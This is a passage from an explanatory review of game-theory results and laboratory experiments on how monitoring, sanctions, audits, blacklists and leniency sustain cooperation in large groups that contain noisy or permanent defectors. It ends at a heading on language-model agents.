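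The newer formula gives a tighter limit when the signal combines everyone's actions and players are very patient. For a signal that reports whether the number of defections exceeds some threshold, again with a failure rate of 10%, Pai and colleagues' limit falls below 0.1 at 1.1 million players when δ = 0.99, and the newer limit does so at 880,000. At δ = 0.999, the figures are 113 million and 8.9 million. The gap widens because the older limit grows in proportion to 1/(1−δ), and the newer one only in proportion to its square root.

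Pai and colleagues also applied their theorem to a version of Green and Porter's market in which the price depends on average output. As the number of firms grows, each firm's effect on the price shrinks while fluctuations in demand stay the same size. Eventually no firm has a reason to restrict its output, and price wars cannot sustain the cartel.

The older theorem applies to every player in every round, but only if the signal hides everyone. The newer one covers any signal. Because it limits only the average temptation, a few players may still have strong incentives. Sugaya and Wolitzky give an example with one seller and many buyers. The buyers want to buy if the quality is high, and only the seller is tempted to cheat. One bit of information about the seller's action can then sustain trade with any number of buyers. With a failure rate of 10%, a δ of 0.59 is enough. How hard a group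 is to monitor depends on how many members would gain by defecting, which can be much smaller than N.

### When the noise is shared

The limit of C/N per player holds only if players tremble independently. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that if players interact in separate clusters of K members, and noise is independent between clusters but not within them, the limit becomes K × C/N. With clusters of ten, the figure of 880,000 players rises to 8.8 million. If the whole group shares its noise, K equals N and the group size cancels out. The limit in the example is then about 94 times the payoff range, so it rules nothing out, however large the group.

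Shared noise can help sustain cooperation. Suppose accidental failures always affect every member of a group at once, for example because they all depend on the same server. A member that fails alone must then have done so deliberately, so a signal that reports lone failures can sustain cooperation in a group of any size.

Partial correlation can have the same effect. In Anchan and Sen's model, with a correlation of 0.5 and a failure rate of 1%, a shared draw decides everyone's outcome in half of all rounds. In a group of 1,000, a deliberate defector would therefore be the only member to fail in about half of all rounds. Without a defector, exactly one member would fail in only about 0.02% of rounds, because when members fail independently, several usually fail at once. Correlation can therefore make deliberate defection easier to detect, even though it makes spare agents less useful. Sugaya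 and Wolitzky leave open how much of their theory holds when noise is only partly independent.

### Random audits

A large group does not need to watch every member all the time. Sugaya and Wolitzky consider audits that publicly reveal each player's action with probability C/N, independently of the others. They prove a folk theorem for this case. The group can sustain almost any outcome that every player prefers to the equilibria of the one-shot game if

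(1−δ) × N × log N / C

is small enough. Cooperation is impossible when the same expression without log N is large. Random audits therefore come close to making the best possible use of limited information. The gap between the two conditions grows slowly, since log N only doubles between 1,000 and a million players.

In the doubled common pot, a member saves almost 1 unit by withholding its contribution of 1. To deter this, the group could audit 2% of its members each round, impose a 50-unit fine on those that failed to contribute, and expel any that refuse to pay. At δ = 0.99 and ε = 1%, future membership is worth about 97 units, so members would rather pay the fine than leave. Deliberate defection raises a member's expected fine by as much as the contribution it avoids, so the member gains nothing by defecting. A member that always tries to contribute pays an average of only 0.01 units per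 round in fines for accidental failures.

Auditing 2% of members per round works for a group of any size, but the number of audits has to grow with the group, from 20 per round for 1,000 members to 20,000 for a million. If the group kept auditing only 20 members per round, then beyond about 1,900 members, a fine large enough to deter defection would exceed the value of membership.

This example assumes that the group can collect fines and expel members. In the theorem, the only punishments are lower payoffs in future rounds. Even when everyone benefits from a common pot, the group can lower the payoffs of members in bad standing by requiring them to contribute more often while others rest.

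To prove the theorem, Sugaya and Wolitzky divide the game into long blocks of rounds. Each player has an account that records rewards and penalties from its own audits. The balance at the end of a block affects how well the player does in the next one. Rewards and penalties average out to zero if the player follows its strategy, so the balance usually stays small compared with the length of the block.

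Occasionally, bad luck pushes a player's balance so far that the group can no longer add to the penalty. That player then has no reason to cooperate, and everyone else has to change their behaviour for the rest of the block. The chance of this falls exponentially as blocks get longer, but a larger group has more balances that could reach the limit. Block length, and with it the patience required, therefore has to grow with log N. The argument assumes that monitoring produces a separate signal for each player, since otherwise one player could affect another's balance.

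### Punishing everyone

Collective sanctions need far more patience. Sugaya and Wolitzky examine equilibria in which the players' future payoffs always move together, as in a price war. They prove that such equilibria can support cooperation only if 1/(1−δ) grows almost exponentially with N. (Their theorem also allows two camps whose payoffs move in opposite directions.) Better monitoring does not remove this requirement, because a punishment that falls on everyone is the same whoever failed, even if the group can see who it was.

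The best collective sanction is a rule that punishes everyone when the number of successes falls below a threshold. In a large group, the number of successes roughly follows a normal distribution with standard deviation √(ε(1−ε)N). Suppose the threshold is z standard deviations below the average. The rule has to meet two requirements:

- A deliberate defection must be likely enough to trigger the punishment to outweigh the gain from defecting.
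- The punishment must not happen so often by accident that it uses up everything the members gain by cooperating.

The chance that one defection changes whether a punishment occurs, divided by the chance of a punishment, is about z/√(ε(1−ε)N). To meet both requirements, this ratio must not fall below a fixed level as the group grows, so z must grow with √N. But the chance that one defection changes the outcome is proportional to e^(−z²/2), so it shrinks exponentially with N. The punishment must grow exponentially to compensate. Because it consists of lost future payoffs, it can grow that much only if the players value exponentially many future rounds.

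The next table applies this to the doubled pot. The members cooperate until more than k of them fail in one round, then stop for good, which is the harshest punishment available. The failure rate is 1%, and k is the value that requires the least patience.

| Group size N | Average failures per round | Failures tolerated (k) | Lowest possible 1/(1−δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
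| 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 4,100 |
| 10,000 | 100 | about 200 | more than 10^20 |

A large group has to tolerate about twice the expected number of failures. At δ = 0.99, where 1/(1−δ) is 100, collective punishment stops working at about 380 members, while the audits described above would still work in a group of a million. Punishing everyone is reasonable in small groups, especially if finding out who failed takes a lot of effort.

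Collective sanctions work if the members are sufficiently reliable and patient. The group can then reserve punishment for rounds in which every member fails. But with ten members who each fail 1% of the time, this happens by accident in only one round out of 10^20, so a player would have to care about the extremely distant future for the threat to matter.

Large groups that cooperate in practice often rely on targeted sanctions. Sugaya and Wolitzky mention the Quebec maple syrup federation, a legal cartel of more than 7,000 producers that accounts for over 90% of Canadian production. Its producers don't seem to fear starting a price war, but the federation monitors each producer's sales, and those who break its rules can face searches, fines and eventually the loss of their farms.

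Such examples are consistent with the theory but do not test it, since a cartel with legal powers has easier ways to punish a member than a price war. In an experiment reported in *Norms and Sanctions as a Basis for Promoting Cybersecurity Practices* (2020), participants earned an average of 373 points when sanctions fell on individuals and 334 when they fell on the whole group. They also sat out twice as many rounds under group sanctions. The experiment did not vary group size, so it does not show whether the advantage of targeted sanctions grows with N. Sugaya and Wolitzky call for experiments on their prediction that, in large groups, targeted sanctions work much better than group sanctions even when information is scarce.

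## Groups that contain a few permanent defectors

A trader in a large market may deal with a different stranger every day and learn only how that stranger behaved. Game theorists model this as a population of N players who meet in random pairs each round to play the prisoner's dilemma. Each player sees its partner's action but not who the partner is, so the victim of a defection cannot single out the defector later.

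In 1992, Michihiro Kandori showed that such a population can still cooperate by using contagion strategies. Every player cooperates until a partner defects, and from then on defects against everyone. After a first defection, the number of defectors roughly doubles each round at first, because each defector turns its next partner into another. In a population of 1,000, about 64% are defecting after ten rounds and almost everyone after 13. With the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the prospect of this spread deters a first defection if 1/(1−δ) is at least about 14. For a population of a million, the threshold is only about 29, because defection takes ten more rounds to reach everyone.

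As Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) recount in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, Kandori warned that even slight noise would destroy cooperation completely, and suspected that this was why such norms are rare. In 1994, Glenn Ellison responded with a version that withstands trembles (accidental defections), in which all the players start cooperating again after an occasional random event that everyone can see. But this result applies to a fixed population as the failure rate goes to zero. If 1,000 players each tremble 1% of the time, about ten new contagions start every round.

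Ellison also conceded that contagion would fail to sustain cooperation if a single player were "crazy" and always defected. Such a player causes defection to spread again after every restart.

### Not knowing how many defectors there are

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, prove that no strategy can cope with permanent defectors if the population is large and anonymous. If each player independently has a probability ε of being a permanent defector, a randomly chosen player fails at least as often as one that trembles at rate ε, but the same players fail in every round.

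Any other player can imitate a permanent defector. If there are ten real ones and one player imitates them, the rest of the population behaves as if there were eleven. The others can't recognise the imitator, so they can't treat it worse than anyone else. Defectors also earn more than cooperators, since both meet the same mix of partners and only cooperators give something up to help them. Players therefore refrain from imitating defectors only if one more defector would greatly reduce cooperation across the population.

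A player who imitates a permanent defector cannot sharply reduce cooperation at every possible number of real defectors. If the population stops cooperating when it contains more than k defectors, an imitator makes a difference only when there are exactly k real ones. With 10,000 players and ε = 1%, there are 100 defectors on average, but the number often differs from that by ten or more, and no particular number has more than about a 4% chance. The population could instead reduce cooperation slightly for each defector, but then an imitator would lose only a little.

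For the prisoner's dilemma, Sugaya and Wolitzky turn this argument into a limit on the players' average payoff U, measured so that full cooperation gives 1 and full defection gives 0:

U ≤ (1+G) / min(G, L) × Δ

On the same scale, G is the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator, and L is the loss from cooperating with a defector. Δ is the probability of the most likely number of defectors among the other N−1 players. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, G is 1 and L is 1/2, so the limit is 4Δ. At ε = 1%, it takes these values:

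| Players N | Expected defectors | Δ | Largest possible U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 37% | no limit |
| 1,000 | 10 | 12.6% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 4.0% | 16% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.4% | 1.6% |

The discount factor does not appear in the formula, so more patience cannot overcome this limit, although it could overcome the limits on large groups in the previous section. Better monitoring does not help either, because the limit applies even if everyone learns exactly how many players defected in each round.

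Uncertainty about the number of defectors is a bigger obstacle than the number itself. If 1,000 players knew that exactly ten of them were permanent defectors, they would notice an eleventh player defecting and could punish everyone until that player stopped. Sugaya and Wolitzky expect, but have not proved, that sufficiently patient players could then get almost the payoff of always cooperating. With the payoffs above, that would be about 98.5% of the full gain, compared with at most 50% when each player is independently a defector with probability 1%.

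An average of just one defector per population can prevent players from achieving most of the gain from cooperation. If ε = 1/N, Δ is close to 1/e, or 37%, in any large population. When G and L are both large, the factor in front of Δ is close to 1, so the players can achieve little more than 37% of the gain. Very patient players using contagion strategies do achieve about 37%, because there is a 37% chance that the population contains no defectors. With the milder payoffs in the table, the formula sets no limit when ε = 1/N.

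Cartels have the same weakness. Suppose some firms may not know about an agreement to restrict output, and so always produce as much as they would without it. In a standard market model where the price falls in proportion to output, Sugaya and Wolitzky show that total profits go to zero as the number of firms grows, however patient they are.

### The best size for an anonymous group

One remedy is to split the population into smaller groups, each of which is less likely to contain a defector. The disadvantage is that members have fewer people to trade with. In the draft, Sugaya and Wolitzky assume that a member's opportunities to trade grow in proportion to the size of the group. With very patient players and contagion strategies, cooperation lasts only if nobody is a permanent defector, so each member's average payoff is proportional to

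N × (1−ε)^N

This is highest when N is about 1/ε. At ε = 1%, the best size is therefore about 100.

| Group size N | Chance of no defector | Payoff (N × chance) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 50 | 61% | 30 |
| 100 | 37% | 37 |
| 200 | 13% | 27 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 3 |

Even at the best size, the group fails 63% of the time. Members accept that risk because a successful group of 100 offers each of them ten times as much trade as a group of ten. If ε fell to 0.1%, the best size would rise to about 1,000.

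Contagion is an especially harsh response, so Sugaya and Wolitzky also consider strategies that reduce cooperation gradually as the number of defectors rises. They require that no player would want to change its strategy even if it learned how many defectors there were. Under this requirement, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each defector must reduce the others' payoffs by at least a quarter, and the best group size is 4/ε, or 400 at ε = 1%. They conjecture that players can come arbitrarily close to this outcome.

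Small groups can be better here even for extremely patient people, whereas the usual explanation for small circles of trust is that people are too impatient to cooperate with those they rarely meet. The best size depends on how common defectors are. This conclusion depends on how the group responds to defectors. The limit on U in the previous table falls only with the square root of N, while trade grows with N itself. Larger groups would therefore always be better if they could reach that limit, but Sugaya and Wolitzky do not know whether they can.

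### Recognising defectors without talking about them

Players who recognise one another can cooperate despite permanent defectors by defecting forever against any partner who has defected against them and continuing to cooperate with the rest. A player who defects against one partner then loses only that partner's cooperation, and in a population of N, any two players meet once every N−1 rounds on average. With the usual payoffs, cooperation therefore requires 1/(1−δ) to be at least about N, where δ is the discount factor.

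Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *Communication and Community Enforcement*, prove that players who cannot talk to one another cannot do much better. If 1/(1−δ) grows more slowly than N, cooperation disappears as the population grows. Their earlier draft proved this only for growth slower than √N.

The reason is that players learn too little to identify the defectors in time. Each round, a player learns only whether its partner cooperated, which is one bit of information. Punishing the right players requires information about each of the N players, but after k rounds a player has only k bits. If k is much smaller than N, that is only a little information about each one.

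With a million players and ε = 1%, any one player affects a one-bit report on the total at most 0.4% of the time, as in the previous section. Ten bits could report separately on each tenth of the population, which raises this to 1.3%. Reaching 37% would take one report for every 100 players, or 10,000 bits. The proof uses the same information theory as the channel-capacity limit in the previous section, and shows that more elaborate reports cannot change how the required number of bits grows.

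### Sharing blacklists

Conversation solves this problem by conveying many bits at once. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's simplest scheme, every player keeps a blacklist of those it believes have defected against someone other than a permanent defector. Partners exchange blacklists before each game, and each then defects if its partner is on its own list and cooperates otherwise.

The number of players who have heard about a defector roughly doubles each round, so the news reaches everyone in a number of rounds proportional to log N. The news spreads no faster than defection does under contagion strategies, but players now learn who defected, so they can exclude that player and keep cooperating with the rest.

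The table compares the patience these strategies require with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, when permanent defectors are either absent or rare.

| Situation | 1/(1−δ) for 1,000 players | 1/(1−δ) for a million players |
|---|---|---|
| No defectors, contagion strategies | 14 | 29 |
| Some defectors, anonymous players | no patience is enough for full cooperation | no patience is enough for full cooperation |
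| Some defectors, visible identities, no talking | about 1,000 | about 1 million |
| Some defectors, visible identities, shared blacklists | about 14 | about 29 |
| Trembles every round, visible identities, no talking | unknown | unknown |

The required patience cannot grow much more slowly than log N, because at most 2^t players can learn of a defection within t rounds. But the messages must get longer as the population grows. With a million players and ε = 1%, a complete blacklist contains about 10,000 names. If players could exchange only a fixed number of bits per meeting, the required patience would again grow in proportion to N.

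The case in the last row of the table is unsolved because trembles give each player a new chance to fail in every round. The early draft stated that the required patience grows at least as fast as the fourth root of N, but the final version leaves the question open. Trembles would also make the simple blacklist fail, because it never removes a name. At a failure rate of 1%, a typical player would make its first mistake after about 100 rounds and lose all its partners soon afterwards.

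Even without trembles, the simple scheme is only approximately an equilibrium. A player may occasionally learn that almost everyone is a permanent defector. It then has little future cooperation to lose, so it gains by defecting against the few cooperators it meets. Others may stop cooperating because they worry that their partners have reached this conclusion.

Sugaya and Wolitzky fix this with a much more complicated scheme, in which players cooperate only after learning that enough of the population is willing to. Each report also names everyone who passed it on, as in "Alice heard from Bob that Carol defected against David", so players can ignore reports about Carol that came through Carol. Sugaya and Wolitzky did not determine how well such systems withstand players who lie maliciously.

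### Punishing defectors more than everyone else

Knowing who defected is useful only if the group can do something about it. *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) shows that cooperation fails in a large population if defectors always earn more than the average player, by a margin that grows with the share of players who cooperate. In that case, players who could cooperate prefer to defect too.

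In some public goods games, members can send money to those who contribute. These rewards only move money between members, and a small transaction cost makes them slightly poorer on average. A free rider benefits from the public good without paying for it or for the rewards, so it does better than the average member. Voluntary rewards therefore cannot sustain contributions in a large population that is likely to contain some permanent defectors. Compulsory fines can sustain contributions because they reduce the free rider's payoff below the average.

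Blacklists work in the prisoner's dilemma because players can refuse to cooperate with a defector and still cooperate with one another. They would stop working if each act of cooperation also gave a large enough benefit to everyone outside the pair, because blacklisted players would receive that benefit too.

### Seeing part of a partner's record

Sugaya and Wolitzky note that cooperation is possible in a population of any size if each player learns its current partner's standing. One bit is then enough because players need to know only about the partner they are about to meet, not the whole population.

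*Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) studies an infinite population in which each player sees a small random sample of its partner's past actions. A very small share of players follow fixed strategies regardless of their payoffs. Because of these players, a partner who has often defected is more likely to defect again, so the sample helps predict what the partner will do.

Whether this helps depends on whether players gain more by defecting against a defector or against a cooperator. If they gain more against a defector, they punish partners with bad records out of self-interest. Cooperation can then survive if players see at least two of a partner's past actions. They all cooperate after seeing no defections and defect after seeing two or more, while some also defect after seeing one.

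If defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector, players prefer to defect against partners with good records. A player that always defects then meets more cooperation than others do, and cooperation collapses. This happens with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, where defecting gains 2 against a cooperator (5 − 3) and 1 against a defector (1 − 0). If the payoff for cooperating with a defector were −2 instead of 0, defecting would gain 3 against a defector and cooperation could survive.

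Sugaya and Wolitzky cite this model as one where permanent defectors help. That is true of this strategy, but Heller and Mohlin point out that other strategies could sustain cooperation with any of these payoffs if there were no committed players. They restored this result for groups with committed players by changing the record to show only what a player did when its partner cooperated. Players can then punish defectors without damaging their own records.

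Visible records also let a population tolerate some accidents. *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* (Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2024) models joint projects that can fail even when both partners cooperate. After a failure, each partner loses its good standing only with a certain probability. If 11% of such projects fail, the population can sustain some cooperation as long as defecting adds less than half the payoff from mutual cooperation. Accidental failures do more damage here than in a fixed partnership, because players who lose their standing cause their later partners' projects to fail too.

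These results all assume that players cannot edit their records. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2024) lets players erase evidence of their past actions, as a restaurant might by paying a customer to withdraw a bad review. A player's prospects then never get worse, so the only reason to cooperate is to improve them. Once a player has the best possible record, it can defect for the rest of its life and keep that record. If players live long enough, they almost never cooperate on average, even though none of them is a permanent defector at the start.

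Some cooperation is possible at intermediate lifespans when defecting gains a player less against a defector than against a cooperator, which is the opposite of Heller and Mohlin's condition. In Pei's example, "juniors" have never cooperated and "seniors" have done so at least once. Juniors cooperate with seniors and sometimes with one another, while seniors defect against everyone. Juniors accept this because they will become seniors themselves. If players live too long, seniors are so numerous that few juniors remain to cooperate with them, and becoming a senior no longer makes up for what a player loses by cooperating.

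## Laboratory experiments with people

Theory describes what players could achieve if they calculated correctly and expected the others to do the same. Economists have paid volunteers to play the games and compared the results with the theory. People tend to cooperate less than theory would allow in large groups, but sometimes cooperate more in pairs facing frequent errors.

### The minimum-effort game

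Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had groups of 14 to 16 students play the minimum-effort game for money. Each student chose an effort from 1 to 7 and received, in dollars,

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

Each student got $1.30 for the round if everyone chose 7, and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 got $0.10. The students learned the lowest effort anyone had chosen after each round, but they could not talk to each other.

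Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, reports that efforts varied widely in the first round and then fell quickly. By the tenth round, 72% of the students had reached the lowest effort. Most groups then played a version in which effort cost nothing. There, 84% chose 7 immediately and 96% did so by the fifth round, so they evidently understood the game. When effort became costly again, 84% were choosing 1 within five rounds.

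In the last part of the experiment, some of the same students played in pairs with the original payoffs. When they kept the same partner, 90% reached effort 7 within seven rounds, although they had just seen effort collapse in a large group. When they changed partners every round, their efforts showed no clear trend.

*Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) combined the results for large groups and fixed pairs with those of four similar studies. The table shows the lowest effort in each group in the fifth round.

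| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Compounding alone would have produced a much smaller decline. If 86% of pairs succeed because each person independently chooses 7 with 93% probability, then 80% of groups of three and 64% of groups of six should succeed. The actual figures were 18% and zero. People in larger groups probably expected someone to hold back, and they reduced their own effort after seeing that someone had.

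This fits the theories based on players' doubts about one another. Effort here returns twice its cost if everyone matches it, as in the earlier stag hunt with b = 2c. With those payoffs, risk dominance and global games both put pairs exactly on the borderline between high and low effort, and predict low effort in any larger group. Quantal response models also predict that effort falls as groups grow. By contrast, if the only problem were that people sometimes dropped to effort 1 by accident, choosing 7 would remain worthwhile in a group of 16 up to a failure rate of about 4.5% per person. Trembling-hand perfection does not predict which effort level players will choose, since Crawford points out that all seven equilibria satisfy it.

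Fixed pairs did better than expected from the borderline, probably because each player could influence the other. Choosing 7 against a partner who chooses 1 costs $0.60 in that round, but the player recovers this in one further round if the partner then switches to 7. In a group of 15, one person's high effort doesn't change the lowest effort, so nobody else learns of it.

Large groups also did better when they could tolerate a few low efforts. In a related experiment by van Huyck and colleagues, the payoff in groups of nine depended on the median effort, so five members were enough to keep it high. Within ten rounds, almost all these groups settled on the median of their first round instead of falling to 1. The payoffs penalised members for straying from the median in either direction, which discouraged the free riding that threshold rules often encourage.

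The minimum-effort game was probably harder because people's first choices varied, and a group of 15 is likely to include someone cautious. Copies of one language model with the same instructions might choose more alike, which would make group size matter less, but they might also all choose 1.

### Growing a group slowly

Many firms are much larger than these groups and still coordinate. Weber suspected that they succeed partly because they start small, and tested this with 204 students in 17 sessions of 12. The game was the same, except that every payoff was $0.40 lower.

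In five sessions, all 12 students played from the start, and the lowest effort fell to 1 every time. In the other 12 sessions, two students began and the rest joined later, almost always one at a time, on a schedule that everyone knew. In nine of these sessions, newcomers had seen each earlier round's lowest effort before they joined. In the remaining three, they had waited in another room and knew nothing about the group's history.

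When the nine groups with informed newcomers reached 12 members, three still had a lowest effort of 7, three had a lowest effort of 3, 4 or 5, and three had fallen to 1. All the groups with uninformed newcomers had fallen to 1 by the time they reached eight members. There were few sessions, however. If each session counts as one observation, a difference as large as the one between the groups with informed newcomers and the groups that started with 12 members would arise by chance about one time in ten.

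Adding people was risky even when the newcomers knew the group's history. Across all the growing groups, 24 of the 34 drops in the lowest effort happened in a round when the group grew. One group seemed to develop a rule that the lowest effort fell by 1 whenever someone joined, and several members began to lower their effort in anticipation.

Slow growth reduces people's doubts about one another, but it does not make them more reliable. With these payoffs, full effort in a group of 12 is worthwhile only if each member's failure rate is below about 6%. People can fail much less often than that. In Weber's most successful session, the students made more than 130 choices over 22 rounds and never chose less than 7.

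Knowing how fast to grow a group is difficult. In another experiment, Weber let one participant act as a manager who decided when to add members. All four managers grew their groups too quickly at first, and effort fell. Two of them started again, grew more slowly, and reached 12 members with lowest efforts of 6 and 7.

People can also build large groups without a manager. In *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2017), people could leave groups and merge them in a version of the game where larger groups could earn more. Large groups with efficient outcomes prevailed in most communities. They grew from small groups whose members made the maximum effort and seemed to trust one another not to panic when effort dipped temporarily. This tolerance helps when people sometimes slip, because one low choice need not lead everyone else to lower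 their effort.

### Leniency in noisy prisoner's dilemmas

People show similar tolerance in the prisoner's dilemma. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012), people played repeated games in which their intended actions did not always take effect. They met anonymous partners at random and could not talk. The payoffs and error rate allowed cooperation to be an equilibrium in some versions of the game but not in others, and people cooperated substantially more in the versions where it could be.

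In those versions, cooperative strategies also earned more than uncooperative ones. The successful strategies were lenient, meaning they did not retaliate after the first defection. Many were also forgiving, meaning they tried to return to cooperation after punishing the other player. A lenient player waits for more evidence before punishing, whereas generous tit for tat decides at random whether to forgive each defection.

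Waiting for a second defection before punishing helps a player tell mistakes from intent. Suppose that 10% of intended actions turn into their opposites. A partner who always means to cooperate defects in 10% of rounds, and a partner who always means to defect does so in 90%. The second partner is nine times as likely as the first to defect in a given round, and 81 times as likely to defect twice in a row. A player who waits for the second defection rarely punishes an innocent partner, and gives a real defector only one extra round to exploit them.

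Fudenberg and colleagues also found that people used many different strategies, which suggests they had not fully learned what to expect from one another. The main result seems robust, because Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2016, and FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, records their attempt as successful.

### When players can prove a defection

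If leniency helps because players cannot tell accidents from deliberate defections, better evidence might make it unnecessary. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, tested this with 144 students and analysed data from 136 of them. The students played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs, each with a new partner, and could chat for two minutes before each game. The average payoff per round was 26 points each if both players cooperated and 16 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector averaged 34 and the cooperator 8.

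Instead of seeing each other's actions, both players saw two signals, one about each player's action, and each signal was wrong 20% of the time. In half the sessions, the two signals were independent. In the other half, they were always identical if both players had taken the same action, and independent if the players had taken different actions. In these sessions, identical signals could both be wrong, but different signals meant that exactly one player had defected, so a player who had cooperated knew it was the partner.

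With correlated signals, players can cooperate until the signals differ and then defect for the rest of the game. This strategy never leads two players who follow it to punish each other by mistake, and it is an equilibrium if the discount factor is at least 0.54. With independent signals, cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 0.81. In the experiment, each game continued after every round with probability 0.8, which serves as the discount factor, so in theory players could sustain cooperation only with correlated signals.

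The students cooperated 78% of the time with correlated signals and 79% with independent ones. In the last three games, cooperation fell faster with correlated signals, by 19 percentage points over the first five rounds, compared with 9 points with independent signals.

Many students noticed the correlation and used it. Bao and colleagues estimate that 40% followed the permanent punishment strategy and another 16% defected only in the round after the signals differed. With independent signals, 76% seemed to cooperate regardless of what they saw. Cooperation rates differed most after a round in which a student cooperated and received a good signal about their own action but a bad one about their partner's. After such a round, students cooperated again 79% of the time with independent signals, but only 33% of the time with correlated ones.

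Better evidence therefore helped players detect defections but also made them less lenient. Some students defected, and the punishments that followed offset the benefit of avoiding mistaken punishments. If everyone had meant to cooperate, harsh punishment would have done no harm, because the signals would never have differed. A group that can identify failures with certainty may still do better by forgiving some of them.

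Leniency was essential with independent signals. When both players cooperate, at least one signal is wrong in 36% of rounds, so permanent punishment after any bad signal would have ended cooperation in fewer than three rounds on average. But leniency left the students open to exploitation. Someone who always defected against a student who always cooperated would have averaged 34 points instead of 26, yet only about 12% seem to have always defected. Bao and colleagues suggest that the chat may have made people care more about their partners. The discount factor was only just below the level that cooperation requires in theory, so the experiment does not show that people would cooperate as much if it were further below.

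In these experiments, the researchers set the error rate and generated the errors at random, so a bad signal did not suggest that a partner was careless or getting worse. When real colleagues or AI agents fail, the others must also estimate how often failures are likely and whether they are independent, which could make it harder to decide how lenient to be.

### Talking about what happened

*Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty* (Dvorak and Fehrler, 2018) found that communication made cooperation more efficient whether players saw each other's actions perfectly, shared the same noisy signals, or each received private ones. The timing of communication also seems to matter. According to Bao and colleagues, a later version of the study found that players who talked only before the game cooperated at a high rate in the first round, but cooperation then declined substantially.

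When signals are private, players can also tell each other what they saw. In *Communication in Repeated Games Under Private Monitoring*, most messages were truthful. The messages increased cooperation when the return from cooperating was low, but had no significant effect when it was high. *Private Monitoring Revisited* reports that shared signals led to more cooperation than private ones when cooperating was costly and brought little benefit. This is consistent with theory, in which misperceptions damage cooperation.

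Conversation is less reliable in larger groups. Weber notes that large groups have trouble with the minimum-effort game even when their members can communicate.

### Repeated dilemmas in larger groups

The effect of group size is hard to isolate because adding members often changes the incentives too. When a common pot is doubled and split equally, for example, each member of a larger group gets back a smaller share of its own contribution. *Cooperation in multiplayer dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) avoided this problem by making payoffs depend on the proportion of other members who cooperated. In its basic game, everyone got 14 if all cooperated and 10 if all defected. A lone defector got 18 and a lone cooperator got 6, whatever the group's size.

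One experiment had 142 participants across six sessions. In each session, the participants played 21 games in groups of two, three, four, six and nine, and the groups changed after every game. A game lasted 60 seconds on average, and players could change their action at any moment. They could see how many members of their group were cooperating, but not which ones.

In the version with a simple choice between cooperating and defecting, people cooperated 57.2% of the time in pairs and 13.2% in groups of nine. Groups of four or more almost never had every member cooperating at once, and they lost nearly all their cooperation within the first minute. With experience, cooperation rose only in the smallest groups, by 29 percentage points in pairs and 45 points in groups of three from the first seven games to the last seven.

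The standard condition for cooperation was the same at every group size, and the games easily met it. Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the decline to players' doubts about one another. Suppose that each player either cooperates until someone defects or always defects, and let p be the probability that any particular member chooses the first strategy. With the basic payoffs, where a lone defector gains as much as a lone cooperator loses, cooperating is worthwhile if

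p ≥ ((1−δ)/δ)^(1/(N−1))

In the experiment, δ was about 0.9983 per tenth of a second. The required p was 0.2% in a pair, 4% in a group of three, 12% in a group of four and 45% in a group of nine. It rises with group size because a single defector is enough to end cooperation.

But all these values are below 50%, so cooperation was risk-dominant even in groups of nine. People therefore did worse than this theory predicts, and worse than the equilibrium condition allows. Reaction times may explain part of the gap. If players need one second to respond to a defection, the required p rises to 26% in a group of four and 60% in a group of nine. Cooperation would then no longer be risk-dominant in the largest groups, but this does not explain why groups of four did so badly.

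In a second version of the experiment, players could use a slider to choose any level of cooperation between none and full. They cooperated much less than when they had only two choices, even though graded contributions had helped reciprocity survive in the earlier simulations by Takezawa and Price. Players could have started with small contributions and gradually increased them, but too few were willing to go first.

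Martínez-Martínez and Normann describe a closely related experiment by Marta Boczoń and colleagues with groups of two, four and ten. In that game, a player benefited from the others' cooperation only if all of them cooperated. Boczoń and colleagues also found that larger groups cooperated less because players doubted the others, but that explicit communication could overcome these doubts. This result is more encouraging than those from the minimum-effort game.

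Larger groups can cooperate more or less than smaller ones, depending on the game. Barcelo and Capraro (2014), in *Group size effect on cooperation in social dilemmas*, found that in games played only once, larger groups cooperated less in a prisoner's dilemma but more in a public goods game. Martínez-Martínez and Normann cite a repeated public goods experiment with 1,110 people, in which larger groups, of up to 100 members, also contributed more. When each contribution to a public goods game returns the same amount to every member, a larger group gains more in total from it. Contributions can rise even when some members give nothing.

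Most of the experiments on repeated dilemmas and minimum effort had no more than 16 people in a group, so they cannot test the predictions that in groups of thousands collective sanctions should fail while targeted ones still work. They do show that doubts about others can prevent cooperation even in groups of four, which are far smaller than the groups in which collective sanctions are predicted to fail.

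The difficulty also arises when people interact in pairs but change partners. In 2013, Gabriele Camera, Marco Casari and Maria Bigoni gave people repeated opportunities to help anonymous strangers at a cost to themselves. Larger groups cooperated less, even though the payoffs and available information were the same. When participants also had tokens with no value of their own, they learned to exchange them for help, which supported cooperation in the larger groups.

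## Whether language-model agents can agree when some are faulty

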